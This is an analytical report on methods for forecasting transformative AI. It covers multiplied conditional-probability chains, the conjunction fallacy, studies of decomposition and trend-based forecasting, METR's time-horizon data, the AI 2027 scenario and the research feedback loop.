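| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | The necessary investment could be enormous |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments will fear for jobs and security |
| AI does not cause a delay | 90% | Very capable AI might advise people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
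| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become a greater risk |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | A depression could reduce investment |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 per cent. They acknowledge that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answer the two obvious criticisms. To the criticism that the chain leaves out alternative routes, they reply that they chose steps generic enough to cover many kinds of algorithm and many possible schedules. They firmly assume only that AGI will run on semiconductor chips, and they defend that assumption at length.

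They say their conditional probabilities already account for a world on its way to transformative AGI. For example, they expect such a world to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. They also expect a higher risk of war and regulation, so conditioning on such a world lowers some of their probabilities. In Silver's contest, surviving one stage was a good sign for the next. But if AGI frightens rival governments, success at the technical steps could make later steps harder.

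These replies answer the cruder versions of the criticism, but choosing ten conditional probabilities is still difficult, and the result is very sensitive to those choices. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60 per cent chance of success becomes 80 and 90 becomes 95, raises the product thirtyfold to 12 per cent, enough to reach the range of the contest's judges. Raising the average per step from 58 per cent, which gives the published result, to 79 per cent would give 10 per cent.

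Many of the steps also depend on how hard AGI is to build, which is unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be fairly easy, with each of ten steps 90 per cent likely, or very hard, with each step 30 per cent likely. Each step then averages 60 per cent, and multiplying the ten averages gives 0.6 per cent. The correct chance that all ten steps happen is 17 per cent, nearly all of it from the easy case. To get 17 per cent by multiplication, a forecaster would have to raise the second step to 75 per cent, the third to 84 and the later ones to nearly 90. Some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' later estimates are that high, but their 16 per cent for cost and 46 per cent for production are not.

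The risk of derailment also depends on when the main technical problems are solved. If they are solved by 2030, a war would have to delay AGI by 13 years to push it past 2043, but if they are solved in 2041, a three-year delay is enough. The 70 per cent for war has to average over all these possibilities, giving more weight to the dates at which earlier steps are most likely to succeed, which is hard to do without a model of the dates.

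Another problem is treating matters of degree as steps that either succeed or fail. Suppose a technology has to become a thousand times cheaper, and three independent sources of savings each have an even chance of cutting the cost by at least a factor of ten. The chance that all three do so is only 12.5 per cent. But if the possible gains are spread evenly around ten on a logarithmic scale, the three together reach a factor of a thousand about half the time, because a large gain from one source can make up for a small gain from another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for such trade-offs within the cost step, where they combine a range of computing requirements with a range of hardware improvements. Progress on one step can also make another easier. Better AI can operate worse robots, for example, and cheaper AI needs fewer chip factories.

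#### What has happened since 2023

Later evidence is mostly about the cost and production steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, or 1.36-fold a year. The rate Epoch AI reports since 2023, 1.49-fold a year, would give about 400-fold over the same period if it continued. That would still leave computers about 250 times less cost-efficient than brains by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, and better algorithms would have to close the remaining gap.

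The growth in chip sales and capital spending that Epoch AI reports is relevant to the production step. It makes it harder to argue that uncertain returns will keep investors away, but it doesn't show that they would pay for the largest expansion Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and the faster progress that followed are evidence for the algorithm step, though none of this evidence settles any of the ten steps.

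If these developments justify raising the cost step from 16 to 30 per cent and the production step from 46 to 60, the total would still be only 1 per cent. Someone who thinks 20 per cent is more reasonable must therefore disagree about most of the steps, or about whether they belong in one chain.

### The defence of multiplication

Multiplying the steps' probabilities together, each conditional on the earlier steps, gives exactly the probability that all the steps happen. If the steps are all necessary for an outcome and together sufficient for it, this is also the probability of the outcome. The rule holds for any number of steps, though a forecaster can misapply it.

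Kaufman had a personal reason to defend it, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, he had put a low probability on the cost being prohibitive because, if scientists could simulate a preserved brain, computers would probably also be cheap.

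He had also looked for other routes. The main one was reviving the body itself, which he gave less than a 0.1 per cent chance because the preservation chemicals are toxic. Gwern thinks such chains are invalid for cryonics, because a person can die outside a hospital and still be preserved, and a cryonics company can go bankrupt without its patients thawing. The two disagree about which events are necessary, so a better rule for multiplying the probabilities would not settle the matter.

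Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. He corrected his first version, in which several categories for "other" problems added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine several successes and then think as if one had really seen them. But he argued that people who estimate a large uncertain project as a whole have little to base their estimate on, and that considering each step helps them avoid being too optimistic about plans. He pointed out that businesses successfully estimate their sales this way, by multiplying the shares of customers who complete each step towards a purchase. This example has limited relevance to AGI, since a business can observe thousands of customers at every step.

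A chain accurately describes some technologies. Gwern accepts an argument from a single failed step if a law of physics rules out every alternative, or if one difficult step has no known substitute. One example is iterated embryo selection, a proposed way of selecting embryos over many generations in a laboratory. It requires scientists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and to derive new stem cells from the resulting embryos, and Gwern thinks there is probably only one effective procedure. Scientists could instead synthesise a human genome from its chemical parts in any of several ways. Gwern therefore expects genome synthesis to arrive first, even though embryo selection had a head start.

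Forecasters can make the reverse of the multiple-stage error by listing too many routes. If ten independent routes to a technology each have a 2 per cent chance of working, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one does. A forecaster who is reluctant to write a number as small as 2 per cent and gives each route 10 per cent will get a total of 65 per cent. Longer lists make this error worse, just as longer chains worsen the multiple-stage error. The error is easier to miss when someone says only that "there are many ways this could happen" without estimating any of them.

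### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982 and reported the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because relations are suspended in both cases. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension, and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

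They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. The forecasters who saw only the suspension could have thought of an invasion or other causes themselves, but apparently gave them too little weight. Each intermediate event in an indirect mechanism can supply a reason in the same way. "Governments restrict AI training after a serious accident" may sound more likely than "governments restrict AI training", although the second is true whenever the first is.

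Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who is worried about discrimination. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a repeat of this test. The average rating was 3.38 among people who saw the feminist version and 2.43 among those who saw only "bank teller", on a scale from 1 (extremely improbable) to 6 (extremely probable). The gap was nearly as large in another wave of the survey.

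The Linda result shows that the error is still common, but it is less relevant to causal forecasts than the Istanbul experiment. Linda's description fits the longer statement better, but being a feminist doesn't cause her to work at a bank. The Istanbul forecasters judged a possible cause and its effect, as anyone assessing an indirect mechanism must. They were also professionals, so experience alone doesn't protect people from the error.

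#### Unpacking

People also judge an event more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group attributed, on average, 58 per cent of deaths to natural causes. Another group gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 per cent, although they covered the same deaths.

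A related experiment used a fault tree, a diagram of the possible causes of a failure. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. With a full diagram, people assigned about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47 per cent to include them. It rose only to 14 per cent because people largely overlooked the causes it left out.

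Unpacking can therefore push a forecast in either direction. Listing ways to build AGI makes its arrival seem more likely, while listing wars, pandemics and other setbacks makes it seem less likely. Gwern tells forecasters to imagine more routes to success, whereas the last five steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' table draw attention to routes to failure. Forecasters have reason to list both, because people shown a fault tree underestimate whatever it leaves out.

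### Explaining a relation that people already know

The Istanbul forecasters saw an outcome with a cause added. The effect can differ when people already know that one thing leads to another and then learn the steps in between.

*Interpolating Causal Mechanisms* (Stephan, Tentori and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments in which people learned how often an effect followed a cause. Some believed that the cause produced the effect directly, while others learned that it worked through an intermediate step. Both groups had the same data about the cause and the effect, but those who knew about the intermediate step judged the relation to be weaker.

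Lowering an estimate after discovering an intermediate step is a mistake if the data already measure the whole relation. Suppose a medicine cures 60 per cent of patients in a trial, and chemists later discover that it works by blocking an enzyme. The enzyme was involved in every cure, so the rate is still 60 per cent. Someone who lowers the estimate because the enzyme step might fail too is counting failures that the trial already included. Stephan and colleagues suggest that people confuse discovering an existing step with adding a new one.

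Forecasters could make the same mistake with compute. The measured effect of training compute on AI performance already includes every intermediate step inside the model, whether or not anyone understands it. A forecaster who reads a detailed account of how training works should not lower their estimate of that effect unless some step might work differently in the future.

Describing a mechanism can sometimes strengthen people's judgements. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* compared people who were given a full mechanism linking a cause to an effect with people who were given none. The mechanism slightly raised ratings of how far the cause produced the effect, and raised ratings of how well the cause explained the effect by more than twice as much. Explanation ratings also depended less than causal ratings on how strongly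 the cause and effect were correlated in the data.

These experiments measured different judgments. Stephan and colleagues asked people to judge the strength of a relation whose frequency they had already learned, so an extra step could look like another place for the chain to fail. In the other study, people rated causation and explanation, and a good explanation supplies a mechanism. Forecasters risk treating the satisfaction of understanding a chain as evidence of its strength.

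### Does decomposition make forecasts more accurate?

The studies of bias show that forecasters make both errors, but not whether decomposition improves forecasts. Most of the early tests of decomposition involved estimating quantities. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong gave 280 people ten estimation problems. Breaking a problem into factors and multiplying them improved estimates of extreme, very uncertain quantities but often worsened estimates of more familiar ones.

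Errors also tend to cancel more when people multiply quantities than when they multiply probabilities. Someone who estimates sales from the size of a market and a company's share of it may guess one too high and the other too low, so the errors partly cancel. But if people avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, most of their errors in a chain of likely steps will be underestimates.

niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how little research there had been on decomposition in the previous 25 years. Few studies had compared it with forecasts that people made as a whole. In one of the exceptions, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal changes and random variation separately. In another, they did better at judging periods disturbed by several special events if they considered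 each event on its own. But the reviewers also cited a warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra judgements tire people out.

None of those tests involved multiplying the conditional probabilities of events, so niplav tried it on GPT-4. The test used 100 Metaculus questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. One prompt told the model to give only a probability. Another told it to list necessary and sufficient conditions, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the results.

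The direct forecasts had an average log score of −0.439, and the decomposed forecasts averaged −0.206. A log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so zero is perfect. With natural logarithms, these averages are equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 64 per cent every time for the direct forecasts and 81 per cent for the decomposed ones. This was a large improvement, and niplav had been 75 per cent confident of the opposite result.

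But only the decomposition prompt let the model reason before answering. niplav thinks multiplication probably does push forecasts too close to zero, but that the benefit of thinking harder outweighed this. A fairer comparison would let the model reason freely under both prompts. A bias towards zero might also have helped with these questions, because only about 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus end in "yes".

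Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came closer to making that comparison. They tried 37 prompts on four language models, using 100 questions, and compared each prompt with a plain request for a probability. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

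| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | No |
| Divide by time | −0.008 | No |
| Divide into events | +0.007 | No |
| Start with a prior and update it | +0.030 | Yes |

Dividing a question into events produced slightly worse forecasts than the plain request, while general reasoning produced slightly better ones. We would expect this if the extra thinking produced most of niplav's improvement, although both differences could be due to chance. Dividing into events also did not lower the forecasts, which averaged 46.0 per cent, compared with 45.3 per cent for the plain request.

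In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt written by superforecasters that told models to think of two or three related statements and estimate how each would change the odds if it were true. The prompt made the forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. So the models did badly at an exercise very similar to estimating conditional probabilities. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

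The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions whose answers should be informative. GPT-5 researched and answered them, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Forecasts made with the smaller questions scored better in 94.4 per cent of random resamples of the question set.

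The system used the smaller forecasts and the extra research behind them as evidence, without ever multiplying the forecasts together. The test therefore can't separate the benefit of decomposition from the benefit of the extra research. The improvement came from better calibration, meaning that forecast probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The models became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

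The models in this study tended to overestimate probabilities. Their average forecasts on the full set of questions ranged from 37 to 42 per cent, but only 29 per cent of the events happened. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always ended in "no". Such plans usually need several approvals before a deadline. An announcement makes the result easy to picture, while the approvals are easy to forget, so thinking about the steps should help with these questions.

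niplav calculates that four people could test multiplied probabilities in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, with and without decomposition. A test this small would detect only a large difference. Even with 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues could not completely rule out chance as the reason for the improvement they found.

Researchers would also have to ask people for the conditional probabilities. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares human and AI forecasts, includes questions about combinations of events. It calculates the human forecasts for these questions by treating the events as independent. If two events each have a 50 per cent chance and nearly always occur together, this method gives a 25 per cent chance of both, but the correct answer is close to 50. Such figures are weak evidence of how well people judge a chain.

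### Which error to expect

A forecaster who multiplies many uncertain steps should expect the result to be too low, especially if the steps share a cause or could compensate for one another. One check is to merge neighbouring steps and estimate the combined step directly. The last five steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' table, which cover avoiding serious derailments, multiply to 38 per cent. If a forecaster using this check would put the chance of avoiding all of these derailments at 60 per cent, the two estimates conflict and at least one needs revision.

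A forecaster who judges a chain as a single story should expect the opposite error, rating it too high. The forecaster can check for this by estimating the probability of the final outcome before considering the story. If the story then seems more likely than the outcome did, either the first estimate left out a cause or the second is too high. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also helps, even with rough numbers, because it draws attention to the story's unstated conditions.

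The evidence that forecasters rate long chains too low is weaker than commonly thought. Yudkowsky's argument is logically sound, and the worked examples show that the error can be very large, but Silver's forecast is only one case, and the tests on language models did not find a clear downward bias. Psychologists have shown the opposite error, rating chains too high, in controlled experiments, including one with professional forecasters. But those experiments mostly measured people's first impressions of short scenarios, and a forecaster who spends a day on a chain may do better.

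Whether an estimate is too low or too high also depends on what it is meant to measure. Suppose a forecaster gives a serious AI accident a 20 per cent chance, a 50 per cent chance that the accident would lead to a strong public campaign, a 50 per cent chance that the campaign would produce a law, and a 60 per cent chance that the law would cover large training runs. The product, 3 per cent, is a reasonable estimate for that sequence. It would be much too low as an estimate of the chance that governments will restrict training, because they could also act over jobs, military rivalry or electricity prices, and after an accident they could act without a public campaign.

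For most indirect mechanisms, the best way to use a chain is probably the one Bosse and colleagues tested. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, learns what she can about each, and then judges the outcome again using what she learned. If her new judgement is far from the product of the step probabilities, she can look for a shared cause, missing route or forgotten condition that explains the difference.

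## Have trends forecast technology better than causal models?

Trends have forecast technology costs about as well as the causal models tested against them, and better than experts have. But most of those models had only one causal link, so the tests provide little evidence about long chains. Since 2024, AI has progressed faster than the best-known trend predicted but more slowly than the best-known causal scenario did.

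### Rival laws of cost

Researchers usually compare forecasting methods by hindcasting: they fit each method to the data available at some past date, then check its forecasts against what happened next. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each.

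They tested six formulas. Moore's law predicts cost from the date, Wright's law from cumulative production, and Goddard's law from annual production. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay, a combination of Wright's and Moore's laws, and a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The choice between them mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts would cancel very little of the error.

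Nordhaus's formula combined Moore's and Wright's laws, and the wartime production data suggest that it is close to how costs really behave. But Nagy and colleagues had to drop it from the comparison because, although it fitted past costs well, it made large, erratic errors about later ones. When production grows steadily, the effects of time and experience are hard to separate, so a few unusual years can shift most of the estimated effect from one to the other. A more realistic causal model can therefore forecast worse than a cruder one if nobody can measure its links.

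Wright's law also had an advantage in the test because it was given the production that actually occurred. Someone forecasting a date would have to forecast production too, which adds another source of error. The narrow win for Wright's law therefore doesn't show that it would have beaten Moore's law in a real forecast.

Forecasters who agree on the strength of a link can still disagree about where it applies, such as whether experience in one country reduces costs in another. *The structure of technological learning* examines such assumptions for water electrolysis, which makes hydrogen, and gets materially different cost projections from the same learning rate.

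### How quickly a trend forecast goes wrong

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If a forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* annual changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from getting the average rate wrong, an error the forecaster repeats for every year of the forecast. If the forecaster estimates that rate from five past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and the second is four times as large as the first twenty years ahead.

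Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only six years of data for each forecast. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, although the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Allowing part of each year's shock to carry over into the next year removed this difference. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism, but beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

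They then used more than 30 years of data to forecast the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10 per cent a year. The table shows their formula applied to that case.

| Years ahead | Forecast price, relative to the start | Range with about a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 38% to 97% |
| 10 | 37% | 18% to 76% |
| 20 | 14% | 4% to 43% |

Even a trend based on this much data gives only a rough date. At the top of the ten-year range, the price is twice the forecast, so the industry is about seven years behind schedule.

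A given error in cost corresponds to less time for a technology that improves quickly, but Farmer and Lafond found that such technologies also have larger shocks, which cancel most of this advantage in predicting dates. On their fitted line, a typical annual shock equals about a year of progress for a technology improving at 10 per cent a year, and about ten months for one improving five times as fast.

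### Experts and simple models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' cost predictions for six energy technologies with what Moore's and Wright's laws would have predicted from the same period. They checked both against actual costs in 2019. The laws' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the laws' central estimates were also closer. Experts in this field are often overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

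But every method underestimated progress in almost all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because widespread policies, along with social and market forces, changed the structure of the energy sector. This looks like an indirect mechanism, in which policies raise demand, demand raises production and production lowers costs. The simple laws forecast better than the experts, but a good causal forecast of energy policy might have done better than both.

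The six technologies provide weaker evidence than six independent cases would. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' caution that they studied one period and a set of correlated technologies. If the same policies lowered the cost of several technologies, the underestimates partly had a common cause.

Experts may do better when the question suits what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each project had to customise them. The researchers used the answers to choose a range of learning rates from the past record of similar technologies, then projected costs. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped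 with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This method follows a short causal chain, from design to learning rate to cost, and has data for each link. However, Sievert and colleagues checked it against costs that were already public, and a range can overlap well simply because it is wide.

The broadest comparison of methods, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), covers forecasts of events as well as costs. It classified forecasts by nine attributes, including the method, the technology and the number of years ahead, but only the method and the number of years had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen. Events were as likely to happen earlier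 than forecast as later.

In a study by Fye and colleagues, about 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The paper also cites Albright's review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right, but in each of the other fields, fewer than half were.

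Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were better, and could not explain why. Computing may be easier to forecast because it improves steadily, and may also attract quantitative forecasts because it produces plenty of numerical data. If so, some of the apparent advantage of quantitative methods could come from the subjects that forecasters use them for.

Most published forecasts are never tested this way. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the project behind the study. The project began with 310 verified forecasts, and in a later expansion analysts collected 2,279 from 300 documents. They judged 2,092 of these specific enough to assess but could determine the outcomes of only 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guessing,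 but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

### Simple causal models can also do well

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. Simple methods were more accurate or about as accurate in 84 per cent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave the size of the errors, those of complex methods were 27 per cent larger on average.

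This does not show that trends forecast better than causal models. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, regardless of how many variables it has. They count decomposition as simple. They also include 23 comparisons between causal methods, and the simpler method did as well or better in 19.

One of their examples, a model of American presidential elections, gives equal weight to 27 causal variables. Its error was 29 per cent lower than that of the best of nine established models, which used fewer variables and estimated their weights from past elections. There have been too few elections to estimate the weights well. Nordhaus's cost model failed for a similar reason, because it too was fitted too closely to limited data. A forecaster with little data on a causal chain may do better to use round numbers for its links than to fit them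 precisely.

Some of the comparisons are between trend methods and causal models. In a study of air passenger numbers one to three years ahead, a method that used only past traffic had errors 10.8 per cent lower than the average of ten complex economic models. Green and Armstrong also report that simultaneous equations, which allow variables to affect each other, did not improve accuracy in any of five studies. Of the methods in the review, these equations come closest to modelling a feedback loop.

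The review is weaker evidence for long-run forecasts, because many of its tests covered forecasts only months ahead. The longest forecasts in the largest competitions it covers were for 18 months. Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude, because the meaning of "simple" varied between studies. They are also committed advocates of simple methods, so it would help if someone else repeated the classification.

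### Why long chains remain almost untested

None of these comparisons isolates a chain of several uncertain events and scores it against a trend. The cost laws predict cost from production in one step. Green and Armstrong classify methods by how easy they are to understand, and Fye and colleagues classify them by the technique they use, so neither study separates short chains from long ones. To test a long chain, a forecaster would have to write down the probability, strength and delay of every link, then wait, perhaps for decades, to compare the forecast with what happened.

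Hardly anyone has kept the records needed to compare trend forecasts with causal models. Open Philanthropy searched for systematic studies of forecasts looking at least ten years ahead and found only a few, all with many limitations. Old forecasts were often too vague to check, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is a partial exception. It examines predictions of breakthrough technologies by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and attributes their poor record to the magazine's likely assumption that scientific advances lead to new products. It suggests watching for rapid improvement in components such as computer chips instead. This is some evidence against forecasting from long causal stories, but the paper's account of the magazine's reasoning is partly a guess, and a poor choice of technologies could produce the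 same record.

The way researchers choose technologies also favours trend forecasts. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data for a product that kept the same function, which excludes technologies that failed early or that nobody has built yet. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of the period could not have known which technologies to remove.

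Studying only technologies with long records of improvement can make trend forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose that 60 of 100 new technologies keep improving and the other 40 stall, and that trend forecasts succeed for 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Researchers who study only the first group will find a success rate of 80 per cent, but a forecaster who faces all 100 will succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Indirect mechanisms may also matter most in the cases these researchers leave out, since a new law or a loss of funding can cause a technology to stall.

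### AI as a live test

METR found in a 2025 paper on time horizons that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Sarma and colleagues were still citing this rate in 2026, but it has turned out to be too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, had a 50 per cent time horizon of about an hour. At the seven-month rate, the best model a year later would have reached about 3.3 hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months.

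Two models are not enough to establish a rate, but METR's wider series is similar. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026 gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Both figures come from the same set of tasks, so a change of test can't explain the difference. Later estimates of the doubling time by other organisations are closer to four months.

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. That is about a third of one doubling, so most of the acceleration remains. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which is a more serious problem. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so the series can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down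 since then.

The error came partly from the choice of starting date. A forecaster who had used only the data since 2024 would have come much closer. But Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test well. Using a long record works well when the underlying rate is stable, but it delays the response when the rate changes. Someone who shortens the record after every good year will often mistake a random shock for a new trend.

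#### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. They later compared it with events and estimated that real progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second.

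The scenario's pace was therefore 1.3 to 1.5 times the actual one. If the true doubling time is three to four months, the trend's seven-month doubling time implies 43 to 57 per cent of the actual pace. By this rough measure, the causal scenario came closer than the trend.

That isn't enough to prefer causal scenarios in general. The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and the grade combines many predictions, whereas METR's trend concerns a single measure. The comparison also covers a short period, in which the feedback that makes the scenario dramatic would have had little time to build up. And the scenario was written after the first reasoning models appeared, while most of the data behind the seven-month figure came from before them. A trend fitted only to the most recent models might have been more accurate than both the scenario and the seven-month trend.

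A single grade for the whole scenario also can't show which link was wrong. Progress could be slower than in the scenario because AI helps researchers less than expected, or because companies add computing power more slowly. These errors would call for different corrections to the later dates.

#### Experts on AI

Experts have tended to expect slower progress, as they did with energy. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The benchmark results don't prove that the experts' dates for broader milestones are too late, because an expert who is wrong about when a model will pass a test could still be right that passing it has little to do with replacing workers.

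Experts' forecasts of those milestones have been unstable too. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date moved 13 years closer for machines that outperform people at every task and 48 years closer for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording could change the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same. Nobody can score these forecasts yet because neither milestone has arrived. Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts and the lack of independent checks on influential models to be two of the field's main weaknesses.

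### What explains the faster progress since 2024?

The most likely explanation for the first part of the acceleration is the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen much more slowly for non-reasoning models, which fits this explanation. The comparison exaggerates the effect if companies moved their best researchers and most of their computing power to reasoning models, because that would have slowed the improvement of other models.

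Training compute is a less likely cause, because it has kept growing at about its old rate. Help from AI probably came too late to explain the start of the acceleration. METR investigated faster progress at Anthropic and attributed it mostly to AI, but that faster progress began in October 2025, a year after the first reasoning models.

Sarma and colleagues describe two predictions that AI progress would accelerate because AI would do AI research. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. In a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, automating even a modest share of research speeds up progress substantially. Both expected faster progress, and progress did speed up in 2024, but the first reasoning models seem to have been mainly the work of human researchers. The acceleration may therefore have had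 a different cause from the one Christiano and Davidson predicted.

To deserve full credit, a forecaster would have needed to say before September 2024 that a new training method would speed up progress, and by roughly how much. Neither METR's seven-month trend nor the two arguments that Sarma and colleagues describe included such a prediction. AI 2027 appeared seven months too late to count. New methods had been arriving throughout the period the trend covers, so forecasting faster progress would have required a reason to think that this one would have an unusually large effect.

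The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If a new training method caused most of the acceleration, progress should return to roughly its old rate once developers have used up the method's easy gains. If AI's help with research is now the main cause, progress should keep getting faster as the models improve. Longer tasks would help distinguish the two explanations, since METR's current tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably.

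## How strong is the chain from AI back to AI research?

How far AI can speed up its own development depends on a feedback loop. A better model makes an AI company's research more productive, the extra research makes algorithms more efficient, and those algorithms produce a better model.

The loop gain is the ratio of each boost in AI progress to the one before it in the loop. It has to exceed one for progress to keep accelerating without extra researchers or chips. Most evidence suggests the gain is currently below one, with plausible estimates from about 0.05 to 0.6.

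### How forecasting models include the loop

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson divides research into tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of them, which speeds up research on algorithms and chips and makes effective compute grow faster. The tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Suppose researchers split their time equally among ten tasks and AI takes over five of them at almost no cost. The researchers can then spend twice as long on each remaining task, so the pace of research can at most double. Once AI has taken over nine tasks, research can go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration in this example comes as the last few tasks are automated.

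The timelines model behind AI 2027 represented the loop more simply. It forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model first estimated how long this would take at the 2024 pace of research, then shortened that estimate with a multiplier for AI's help. In the central case, the multiplier started at about 1.1 and rose as the superhuman coder got nearer. It applied only to algorithmic progress, which the model treated as half of all progress.

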